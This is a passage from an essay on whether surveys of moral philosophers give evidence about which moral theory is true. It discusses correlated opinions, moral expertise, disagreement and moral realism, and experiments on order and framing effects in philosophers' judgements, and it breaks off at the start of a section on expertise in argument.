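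Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the two-option theorem that allows for this. They assume only that the shared facts make voters competent more often than they make them incompetent to the same degree. Larger groups still do better, but the probability that the majority is right approaches a limit below 1. That limit is the probability that the shared facts point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If there is a 70% chance that the arguments known in 2020 favour the truth and a 30% chance that they mislead, then the majority of even a very large group of philosophers would have only about a 70% chance of being right.

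Discussion makes philosophers' answers more correlated, but it can also make each philosopher more reliable, because it spreads good arguments as well as bad ones. If someone found a decisive proof of consequentialism and every philosopher read it, their answers would be almost perfectly correlated and also correct. The survey would be good evidence because the proof was good, and the number of philosophers who had read it would add very little to that evidence.

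### The effective number of opinions

A rough way to allow for correlation is to ask how many independent opinions would carry as much evidence as the correlated ones. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the effective number of opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If n answers are independent, the variance of their average is 1/n of the variance of a single answer. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The formula gives the number of independent answers whose average would have the same variance.

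With ρ = 0.1, the 1,152 answers count as about 10. Adding respondents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. To adjust the odds, one can shrink the lead of 63 in the same proportion, to 0.54. The odds of virtue ethics against consequentialism fall from 1,670 to 1 to 1.125 to the power 0.54, or about 1.07 to 1. (This is a shortcut. An exact answer would need a full model of who influences whom.)

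The next table applies the shortcut to several values of ρ, keeping the reliability at 0.36 and starting from equal credences. All the values are illustrative.

| ρ | Effective number of opinions | Odds of virtue ethics against consequentialism | Credence in deontology | Credence in consequentialism | Credence in virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,152 | 1,670 to 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |
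| 0.001 | 536 | 31 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.07 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 between any two philosophers would be too weak to notice, yet it is enough to remove nearly all of the apparent certainty. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of ρ. A single survey cannot determine ρ, because an influence that moved everyone in the same direction would produce the same answers as a widely shared insight.

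The simplest model of influence still gives some feel for the size of ρ. In it, each person copies the same opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. The correlation between two people is the square of that probability, so ρ = 0.1 means that each person has about a 32% chance of copying the leader, which sounds high for a profession with many rival schools. For ρ = 0.01, the chance is 10%.

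Another way to estimate ρ is to ask how far shared influences could have moved the proportion of philosophers who favour the true theory. At a reliability of 0.36, a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to typical movements of about 15 percentage points, a ρ of 0.01 to about 5, and a ρ of 0.001 to only 1.5. Support for virtue ethics alone differed by about 10 points between the comparable departments and the rest, and support for deontology differed by more than 11 points between specialists and other philosophers who took a side. Before Anscombe's 1958 article helped revive virtue ethics, support for it was presumably far lower than in either survey. Movements of 5 to 15 points therefore seem quite possible, which favours the lower two rows of the table over the upper two.

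In those rows the credences are no longer far from the headcount, and at ρ = 0.04 the model gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, the same as the headcount to two decimal places. With the same ρ, it also reproduces the 2009 headcount of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. This happens because, when three theories have similar support, the headcount rule gives nearly the same credences as treating the survey as about 25 independent opinions with a reliability of 0.36. If the reliability were 0.40, the equivalent number of independent opinions would be about 10.

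The agreement breaks down when support is lopsided. If all the respondents chose the same theory, the headcount rule would give it a credence of 1, while 25 unanimous opinions with a reliability of 0.36 would give it only 0.90. For results as even as those of 2009 and 2020, someone who adopts the headcount credences is in effect assuming that philosophers are slightly better than chance at picking the right theory and that more than a thousand of them provide as much evidence as a couple of dozen independent judges, which is not an absurd assumption.

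## Whether moral philosophers are moral experts

The calculations that used a reliability of 0.36 assumed that philosophers favour the true moral theory slightly more often than any false one. No measurement supports this assumption, so it rests on arguments about whether moral philosophers are moral experts and, if so, what kind.

### Strong and weak experts

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A strong expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral theory, and can use it and the ordinary facts to work out what people should do. A weak expert knows which theories philosophers think might be correct and can work out what each one implies, but need not know which is correct. Mintz-Woo compares this to the difference between sound and valid arguments. A valid argument's conclusion follows from its premises,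 and a sound argument is valid and also has true premises.

A weak expert can explain, for example, that factory farming is hard to defend if all suffering matters equally, and easier to defend if only rational beings have rights. A strong expert can also say whether factory farming is wrong.

The argument from surveys needs only a diluted form of strong expertise. Philosophers as a group must do better than chance at identifying the correct theory, but no individual philosopher has to know which it is. Weak expertise does not guarantee this, because a philosopher could know exactly what all three theories imply and still choose between them at random. Such philosophers might be excellent at teaching ethics, but a survey of their views would provide no evidence about which theory is correct.

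Philosophers could be better than chance at identifying the true moral theory without being better at it than anyone else. If dentists favoured the true theory just as often, a survey of dentists would be equally good evidence. If philosophers were better at it than other people, that would explain why anyone should survey them in particular.

### The case for expertise

When Peter Singer published *Moral experts* (1972), some leading philosophers denied that their profession had anything to say about how to live. Singer (2024) recalled in an Oxford lecture that he wrote the article to challenge C. D. Broad's view that telling people what they ought to do is not part of a moral philosopher's job.

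Singer's argument, reprinted in his *Writings on an Ethical Life*, starts from how much work it takes to reach a moral conclusion. One has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for instance, has to allow that their desire to eat it may distort their thinking. He argues that a person who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than someone who lacks both the knowledge and the time.

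In later work, Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: the ability to reason logically, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the major theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect. Mintz-Woo objects to the last. If two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the one who took longer is not the greater expert, just as a good chess player needs less time than a novice to assess a position. He thinks Singer confused what helps people become experts with what makes them experts. The objection seems right, but it barely weakens Singer's case, since philosophers could still have become experts by spending years on the subject.

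A bigger problem is that most of the abilities on the list are those of a weak expert. Singer needs some reason to think these abilities also lead people to true conclusions. One possible reason is that people sometimes reject a theory because they misunderstand what it implies. Some of these theories may be true, and philosophers should make fewer such mistakes.

This works only if the convictions philosophers use to test a theory's implications are roughly right. A slaveholder certain that some people are natural slaves could reason flawlessly from that conviction to a theory that permits slavery. If moral philosophers' shared convictions are badly mistaken, their skill at argument will make them more likely than other people to arrive at a false theory.

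Mintz-Woo mentions, without endorsing it, a related doubt from David Archard. Because moral philosophers draw heavily on common-sense morality, Archard questions whether they can reach moral judgements that other people cannot. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, a reply in *Bioethics*, rejects his argument. One can answer that some people get further than others from a shared starting point. Mathematicians start from the same counting numbers as everyone else and prove theorems that most people could not. But mathematicians can confirm with proofs that they have got further, which moral philosophers cannot do.

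*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* surveyed philosophers and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise. Respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. They were more divided over whether philosophers also judge such problems better, although most thought so.

This is weak evidence of strong expertise, because members of most professions think well of their own judgement. Mintz-Woo also argues that philosophers could not tell by introspection which kind of expert they are. Someone who draws valid conclusions from a theory they believe has the same experience whether or not the theory is true.

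### Disagreement and the limit on reliability

If the three moral theories exclude each other, philosophers cannot be very reliable at choosing between them. In the 2020 survey, 37% of respondents favoured the most popular theory, so whichever theory is true, at least 63% did not favour it. Not all of them need be mistaken, since some were undecided. If we count only people who supported one theory and nothing else, at most 25% of all respondents favoured the true theory.

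Jason Brennan's *Scepticism about Philosophy* (2010) uses disagreement of this kind to argue that some people have no good reason to take up philosophy. He imagines someone with no philosophical views who cares equally about gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. She sees equally able and well-informed philosophers split evenly among ten competing theories of the mind. If she studies the subject and ends up accepting one of the ten, her chance of being right is about 1 in 10. Brennan compares philosophy to boarding a random flight out of Dallas in the hope of reaching São Paulo, except that passengers, unlike philosophers, find out where they have landed.

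Brennan accepts that philosophers might be twice as likely as other people to have true answers, but says this would not satisfy his agnostic, who wants a better than even chance of being right. For example, if 37% of philosophers and 18% of everyone else favoured the true moral theory, philosophers would be about twice as reliable, but most of them would still fail to find it.

So Brennan's argument is a good reason not to adopt the view of whichever philosopher one happens to meet, but a much weaker reason not to use a survey to set one's credences. Setting credences doesn't require choosing a theory to believe, and a theory that is probably false can still be more likely to be true than any other.

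A standard way of scoring credences makes the difference clear. For each theory, take the gap between one's credence and the truth (1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false), square it, and add up the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that the headcount credences from 2020 (0.30, 0.32 and 0.38) happen to be the right probabilities:

| Credences in deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics | Expected score |
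|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.24 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.667 |
| 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 | 0.663 |

Being certain of the most popular theory is much worse than having no preference, as Brennan would predict. Following the survey is only a tiny bit better than having no preference. The table also assumes that the survey gives the right probabilities, which is the point in dispute.

Brennan's agnostic comes close to making the same assumption. She considers the competing theories about equally likely, or perhaps likely in proportion to how many good philosophers accept them. The second view is the headcount rule. On Brennan's argument, philosophers' answers still have some evidential value if they are better than chance, and he never claims that they are no better than chance.

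*Unreliable philosophy* (2012), a blog post responding to Brennan, questions whether philosophy in general is the right group for judging reliability. Moral philosophers may be better at ethics than philosophers as a whole are at philosophy. But specialists in normative ethics also disagree. Of those who took a side, 48.7% supported deontology, so no other theory can have had much more support unless many of them supported more than one. Narrowing the group further, for example to Kantians, would remove the disagreement only by deciding in advance who is right.

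Cross (2015), in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, defends the more limited claim that other people have no good reason to defer to moral philosophers' views on an issue where philosophers with roughly equal credentials disagree. He notes that both sides in the debate about moral expertise had rejected the argument from disagreement.

Cross's claim has less force where philosophers largely agree. In the 2020 survey, 81.7% of those who answered a question about first-trimester abortion thought it permissible and 13.1% impermissible, on an issue that divides the public in many countries. Philosophers who agree this much could be reliable, though their agreement doesn't show that they are. They agree much less about moral theories, so Cross's argument would apply there with full force.

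Even if there is no reason to defer to philosophers, their views may still be a reason to change one's credences. If equally qualified people split 60 to 40, nobody has to adopt the majority's view, but the split may make that view somewhat more likely to be true. The size of the increase depends on how independent the answers are, and it will be small when support for the three theories is this close.

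### The lack of an independent check

Even if some philosophers are strong experts, other people may be unable to tell who they are. The philosopher Sarah McGrath explains the problem in Pierson and Gibert's *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. People can find out which of two weather forecasters is more reliable by seeing whether it rains, and which of two cobblers is better by wearing their shoes. But they have to use their own moral judgement to decide whether Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, is right about morality.

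People choose moral advisers using their own moral judgement, so those with poor judgement will tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes. Those with good judgement will choose well but need the advice least. Someone with no sense of direction can still choose a good guide, because they can see who gets them where they want to go.

McGrath applies the same point to Singer's five marks. An undergraduate who has paid attention in an introductory course could meet all of them. Many professors meet them to a very high degree and still disagree about everything, so the marks cannot identify people who are likely to be right.

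She does not conclude that moral expertise is impossible, or that we have no evidence of who has it. She suggests that people can build up track records. Suppose you and a friend have disagreed about ten moral questions, and after further experience and reflection you now think your friend was right about eight of them. You could reasonably suspect that your friend is also right about some of the questions on which you still disagree. The test is imperfect, because your friend may simply be persuasive and you are still the one judging who was right, though you are now judging after more thought.

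Pierson and Gibert asked whether the same test could work for whole schools of philosophy. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued, respectively, that animal suffering matters and that women should be equal to men, long before most people agreed. McGrath accepted that if utilitarians really have been ahead of their time on so many issues, this counts in favour of their view, though one would have to compare them with Kantians and virtue ethicists.

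A fair comparison would also have to include the utilitarians' mistakes. Mill thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians, and he spent his career at the East India Company. If utilitarians still came out ahead, one should put more credence in utilitarianism than its share of the vote suggests. Track records are therefore at best a reason to weight philosophers differently, whereas the headcount rule weights them equally.

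McGrath also suggests that immoral policies tend to make things go worse, so that unrest, for instance, is some evidence that a society is unjust. This may help in judging particular policies, but it helps less in choosing between moral theories, because the theories disagree about how much bad results count against an act. For example, a deontologist who refuses to kill one person to save ten already knows that more people will die.

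The problem is worse if, as Cholbi argues, the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian might look for someone who predicts well how acts affect everyone's welfare. An Aristotelian might prefer someone of good character with long experience of life, even one who had never read moral philosophy. Surveying professional philosophers rather than, say, experienced nurses assumes that theoretical training is what matters, and supporters of the three theories could reasonably disagree about that.

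Someone using a survey doesn't need to identify individual experts, but without an independent check, they can't measure the group's reliability either. Experiments can reveal some kinds of error, such as giving different answers when the cases come in a different order, but a philosopher whose answers are stable may still be wrong. Anyone who uses a reliability of 0.36 rather than 0.30 is relying on their own opinion of moral philosophers.

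### The lack of convergence

Experts in many sciences have come to agree over time, which is one reason to trust them. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that academic philosophy has adopted a scientific model of inquiry and greatly increased its output, but that philosophers have not converged on answers to the big questions.

Philosophy Now's *The P Word* discusses David Chalmers's argument on this subject and adds that even a consensus might be wrong. For example, most philosophers of mind may now be physicalists, who think everything about the mind is physical, but Chalmers thinks physicalism is probably wrong.

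The results on moral theory fit this pattern. Support for the three theories in the comparable departments barely changed between 2009 and 2020. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, but philosophers have argued about versions of all three theories for centuries.

Philosophers may be better than chance at identifying the true moral theory even if they never converge on it. Suppose 40% of each generation of students come to accept the true theory, and 30% accept each of two false ones. The profession will never converge, but its members will accept the true theory more often than either false one. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about the progress of philosophy as a whole from pessimism about the reliability of individual philosophers, and questions both.

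Moral philosophers' lack of convergence on one moral theory is some evidence against strong expertise. Growing agreement would make us more confident that they were finding the truth, so its absence should make us at least slightly less confident. How much less depends on how strongly we should have expected reliable philosophers to agree.

There are reasons not to expect agreement even among capable philosophers. Gibert points out that philosophers advance their careers by defending new views and attacking accepted ones, which gives them little incentive to agree. McGrath suspects that disagreement would persist even if getting into heaven depended on finding the moral truth, because ordinary moral convictions conflict. Most people think that suffering matters enormously, but also that some acts are wrong even if they would prevent it. Consequentialists may be developing the first conviction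 and deontologists the second. If so, philosophers disagree because their shared starting points conflict, and better reasoning alone may not resolve the disagreement.

Another reply is that scientists disagree about fundamental questions too. *Is moral expertise possible* (2016), which criticises recent defences of moral expertise, discusses Dien Ho's version of this reply. Physicists still disagree about whether their theories describe reality or are only useful for making predictions, but nobody thinks this stops them from being experts.

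The comparison with physicists helps with some moral questions but not with the choice between theories. Physicists who disagree about the nature of their theories still agree on many predictions. Similarly, moral philosophers who disagree about theory agree that it is wrong to torture people for fun, although other people know this too. A survey about deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics covers the questions on which moral philosophers disagree most.

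Philosophers could also make progress by ruling theories out. If there were ten equally likely theories and they refuted five, the probability of each of the others would double from 0.1 to 0.2. Brennan doubts that this helps much, because there may be infinitely many possible theories and because theories thought to be refuted sometimes regain support. His example is Ross's theory of basic duties, which later philosophers revived in an improved form.

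Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers make progress in a different way, by better understanding what each theory implies. A theory's supporters may then revise it to avoid a counterexample, or accept the implication and keep the theory. This kind of progress does not require agreement. In the 2020 survey, 41.7% of the philosophers surveyed said there had been a lot of progress in philosophy, 46.6% said a little, and 3.8% said none. But if the progress consists in understanding, it is evidence of weak expertise.

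### Whether there is a moral truth to find

Nobody can reliably judge which moral theory is true unless a moral theory can be true. The 2020 survey asked philosophers about moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Of the 1,718 who answered, 62.1% accepted or leaned toward realism, 26.1% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 11.8% gave another answer.

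Using this result to defend the argument from surveys would be circular. The 62.1% figure is evidence that there is a moral truth only if philosophers are reliable about realism, and the same doubts about disagreement and the lack of an independent check apply to that question.

*Moral realism and expert disagreement* examines arguments that disagreement among experts is a reason to reject realism, since well-trained people who study the same facts ought to come to agree about them. It concludes that widespread and lasting disagreement among expert moral philosophers is not a problem for realists. Realists can accept that some truths are very hard to find. But the harder the moral truth is to find, the less we can learn about it from a survey, so defending realism this way weakens the case for using one.

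McGrath raised a different difficulty for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there is a moral truth, some people should be better at finding it than others, and deferring to them should be as natural as deferring to physicists. Yet it seems odd for someone to say they are a vegetarian only because their wife says eating meat is wrong. In the podcast, McGrath explains that this seems odd because moral experts are hard to identify, so the oddness does not show that there are none.

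What an anti-realist could learn from a survey depends on the kind of anti-realist they are. The main possibilities are these:

- **Error theorists** think that none of the theories is true, so philosophers' answers cannot be evidence for any of them. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in error theory could still use the survey to divide the other 0.9.
- **Relativists** think that moral truth depends on a person's values or on their culture. For them, a survey of philosophers is relevant only if the respondents have similar values to their own. If they do, what philosophers conclude after years of reflection may be a clue to what the relativist would conclude.
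- **Expressivists** think that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than beliefs about moral facts. On the crudest version, calling something wrong is like booing a sports team, and nobody is an expert on which team to boo. More sophisticated expressivists try to explain how people can still reason well or badly about morality, and how moral claims can in some sense be true. McGrath thinks that the better they succeed, the more room they leave for experts.
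- **Constructivists** think that the right answer is the result of a certain procedure, such as asking whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. (Some call themselves realists of a kind.) People can carry out a procedure well or badly, so there can be experts, just as some people are better than others at long division.

The argument from surveys therefore requires only a standard by which people can get moral questions wrong, and a reason to think that philosophers meet that standard more often than chance would predict. It does not require realism in the strict sense. Relativists would have to read the resulting credences as estimates of which theory is true for them, and two relativists with very different values should draw different conclusions from the same survey.

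### What weak experts can offer

The objections count much less against weak expertise. Philosophers can disagree about which theory is true and still agree about what each one implies. Even an error theorist can explain what utilitarianism implies about eating meat. Other people can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if they couldn't have worked it out themselves.

Mintz-Woo thinks it should be uncontroversial that knowledge of moral theories belongs largely to philosophers. He also cites a 2025 study by Prinzing and Vazquez, which found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Philosophy may improve people's reasoning or attract people who already reason well, but for his purposes either would make philosophers useful guides to what the theories imply.

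If moral philosophers are only weak experts, other people can still use the survey to learn which theories are live options, and all three had too much support to dismiss. But Mintz-Woo defines the theories that might be correct as those that philosophers currently take seriously, and he warns against inferring from this that philosophers are tracking the truth. On that reading, the survey gives an incomplete list of theories worth considering, and a theory's share of the vote doesn't measure the probability that it is correct.

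Weak experts can also help people set their own credences. They can show that a theory contradicts itself and so deserves a credence of zero, or that an apparent objection to one theory also applies to its rivals. For example, someone might put little credence in utilitarianism because it implies that one should kill an innocent person to save a million others. If they then learn that many deontologists would also allow the killing when so many lives are at stake, they should count the implication less heavily against utilitarianism, at least when comparing it with those deontologists' theories.

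In Mintz-Woo's account, philosophers work out the implications of moral theories, and members of the public then compare the theories and their implications in light of their own values and judgements. He expects people to weigh the same implications differently, so well-informed people may end up with different credences.

Weak experts can help with the scores used to calculate expected choiceworthiness, or at least with the order in which each theory ranks the options, because these depend on what the theory implies. The case for philosophers' expertise is strongest on questions about what each theory implies, but the surveys included very few of them. They mostly collected opinions about which theory is true, where the case is weakest.

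## Experiments on philosophers' moral judgement

Experimenters can test whether philosophers' moral verdicts change when only the wording or order of the cases changes, even though nobody can check the verdicts against the truth. Someone who approves of an act described as saving five people, and condemns the same act described as killing one, has made a mistake whichever moral theory is true. If training made philosophers much less prone to such mistakes, we would have a reason to trust their answers more than other people's.

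In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began to find, mostly in studies of students, that untrained people often make these mistakes. Some concluded that verdicts on imaginary cases are poor evidence for philosophical theories. The most popular answer, the expertise defence, is that students' mistakes do not matter because trained philosophers would not make them. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, pointed out that this is an empirical claim about the effects of philosophical training. Several teams have since tested it on philosophers.

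### The order of the cases

The best-known tests are by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of moral cases, in varying order, to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used three kinds of pair:

- **Trolley cases**, such as switching the trolley to a side track and pushing a man off a footbridge.
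- **Moral luck cases**, such as two equally reckless drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody.
- **Acts and omissions**, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer them your own.

The order of the cases influenced the philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else. In the trolley pairs, order affected verdicts on the switch case more than verdicts on the footbridge case. People who first considered pushing the man were more likely to treat the two acts as morally equivalent than people who began with the switch.

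Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) describes a second study, which they designed to give philosophers the best chance of doing well. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case, either the usual footbridge case ("push") or a version in which the agent drops the man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever ("drop"). On the scale, 1 meant extremely good, 4 meant neither good nor bad, and 7 meant extremely bad. These are the average ratings for all participants:

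| Case | When seen first | When seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people who saw the switch case first rated switching as slightly good, and people who saw it second rated switching as slightly bad. The study found no difference between philosophers and other academics in how much order affected their ratings, and it was large enough to detect a small one.

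Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39%, compared with 54%). But the order of the cases affected them just as much.

Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being less influenced by the order of the cases. Among them, 26% rated the two cases the same if they saw the switch case first, and 56% if they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so chance could explain why the effect was larger for them. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were also no less influenced by the order.

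Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising. They still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would change her verdicts depending on the order of the cases. They claim only that they have not yet found a level of expertise at which the order effect shrinks.

The order effect is hard to defend as the result of participants learning something between the two answers. Someone who has just considered pushing a man to his death may reasonably conclude that switching is worse than it would otherwise have looked, which would make the second answer better informed. But 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, so they had little to learn from seeing the other case, and the order effect was no smaller among them.

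### From cases to principles

A philosopher whose judgements about trolley cases waver could still have a settled view of the principles behind those judgements. Views about principles matter more to a survey about moral theories than judgements about cases do, so the most worrying result of 2012 concerned principles.

After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Among the philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. They had presumably thought about it before, but the order of two cases seems to have changed whether a majority accepted it. Philosophers seem to have adjusted the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

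The evidence was always mixed, though. Order also affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern.

The 2015 study did not reproduce the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second, a difference that chance can easily explain. The likely range for the true difference ran from 12 points in one direction to 6 in the other, which excludes a 16-point effect like the earlier one. But the studies differed in several ways. In 2015, participants answered questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the principles, and half were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took the survey under conditions close to the original ones and did not know of the earlier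 research, which is too few to settle the matter.

By contrast, another result from 2015 suggests that the example philosophers saw influenced their view of a general principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming someone face to face, in order to help several others, is better or worse than doing so less personally. Of the philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case, 32% said that the personal way was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen the pushing case. Overall, the experiments show that this kind of influence can occur, but not how often it does.

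### Lives saved and lives lost

The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording, using a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way. Other participants read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved.

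When the problem was about deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme. When it was about people saved, only 32% did. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%, so the wording made a difference of 47 points for philosophers and 40 for everyone else. (The gap between the groups was not statistically significant.)

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, they have a reason to prefer the safe programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then answer a problem the same way when it comes second, since its wording has not changed, but their answers moved closer to an even split. Philosophers who know this literature should also realise that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet they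 were no less affected.

### Whether "you" or "Jim" must act

In *Moral intuitions*, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich (2013) tested whether moral judgements depend on who has to act. Almost no moral theory permits you to do something that it forbids everyone else in the same position to do. The experiment used a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers, but offers to let the rest go if a visiting botanist shoots one. Some participants read that they were the botanist, and others that a man called Jim was. The sample was 62 philosophers with PhDs, recruited at a conference, and 40 undergraduates.

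They also gave 49 philosophers the switch case, with either "you" or "John" at the switch, and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz. The table shows how many said yes.

| Question | Group | "You" | "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is shooting one villager obligatory? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Is shooting one villager obligatory? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
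| Is throwing the switch permissible? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Is throwing the switch permissible? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The philosophers differed from the students only in the direction of the effect. Students demanded more of other people than of themselves, or allowed them more, and philosophers did the opposite.

These samples are small. If about half of the 62 philosophers read each version of the villagers story, the difference between the versions amounts to about eight people's answers. Tobia and colleagues also accept that their results do not count against someone who thinks that only ethicists are experts, because the philosophers they tested worked in all areas of philosophy.

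Later studies of the effect have had mixed results. A follow-up by Tobia, Stich and Gretchen Chapman found it again. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* gives further evidence against the expertise defence, using a thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Some laypeople who would refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. But a larger and more careful study of moral philosophers has since found no difference between judgements about "you" and judgements about someone else.

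### A broader test on ethicists

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five biases on laypeople and on philosophers with a background in ethics. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. In one case, a shark is swimming toward five swimmers, and Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the wording.

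Across all five cases, the framing influenced both groups. The effect looked smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results for individual cases were more favourable to the philosophers. By a strict standard, framing reliably affected philosophers only in the problem about lives saved and lost, but it affected laypeople in the shark case as well. By a looser standard, four of the five biases affected laypeople and three affected philosophers, while the switch between "you" and someone else affected neither group.

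Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases, especially the shark case. The evidence for this is thin. An effect can reach statistical significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another even if the groups hardly differ. Wiegmann also conceded in the discussion below the article that the shark result would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests, though he would still bet that the advantage is real. Even if he is right, nobody could have known in advance which biases philosophers would resist, so a philosopher cannot assume that their own verdict on a new case is unbiased.

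### The order effect in the 2020 survey

The order of the two trolley cases also varied in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Among respondents who would not push the man, 67.1% of those who saw the footbridge case first would switch the trolley, compared with 83.6% of those who saw it second.

This is the same effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, but in a different sample of philosophers, who were filling in a long questionnaire rather than taking part in an experiment about bias. The 16.5-point gap is more than twice the 7.4-point fall in support for switching between 2009 and 2020 among people who took both surveys. The comparison is rough because the two figures have different bases, but it suggests that the order of two questions can affect philosophers' answers more than eleven years of further thought.

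More important for the argument from surveys, Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect between the footbridge case and the question about normative ethics. Considering the footbridge case first did not noticeably push philosophers toward deontology, for example. They may have chosen a theory long before the survey, or they may find the labels loose enough to fit either verdict on the case. The survey could have missed a small effect, and other questions might have influenced the answers. Still, philosophers' answers about the three theories seem less sensitive to question order than their answers about trolley cases.

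### How ethicists behave

Some people doubt ethicists' expertise because ethicists do not seem to be especially good people. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all from universities in five American states. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check some answers against records of what respondents had done.

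Ethicists had somewhat stricter views on some of these matters, such as vegetarianism and charity, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any of them. Earlier studies had mostly found the same. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors, and most philosophers rated the ethicists in their own department as no better behaved than the specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Ethics books also went missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. One of the few results in ethicists' favour was that environmental ethicists left less rubbish behind at conferences. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) put similar questions to professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there arguably did better on eating meat. They also thought giving to charity was more important than professors outside philosophy did, but they gave no more.

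It is tempting to conclude that ethicists know nothing special about morality. But people often fail to do what they know they should, as doctors who smoke demonstrate. Schwitzgebel and Rust set out four simple views of what moral reflection does:

- It leads to moral truths and improves behaviour.
- It leads to moral truths but leaves behaviour as it was.
- It changes neither people's moral views nor their behaviour.
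- It leads people to adjust their moral views to suit what they do anyway.

If ethicists behave like everyone else, that is evidence against the optimistic view that reflection improves behaviour. But it is compatible with the other three views, including one on which ethicists do discover moral truths. If someone began with equal credence in all four views and took the results to refute the optimistic view completely, their credence that reflection leads to moral truths would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. It should fall by less than this, because studies of eight kinds of behaviour cannot refute the optimistic view completely.

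Conduct is even weaker evidence about which theory is true. If consequentialists gave the most to charity, this would show that they take their theory seriously, but a false theory can inspire generosity too. Comparing philosophers' conduct also requires a moral standard. Counting blood donation or voting as good behaviour is fairly uncontroversial, but a deontologist and a utilitarian could disagree about who behaved better when a promise conflicted with helping a stranger.

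### Expertise in argument

Many philosophers would say that the experiments test the wrong skill. On this view, philosophers are experts at building and criticising arguments, and we should not expect that expertise to show up in quick ratings of isolated stories.

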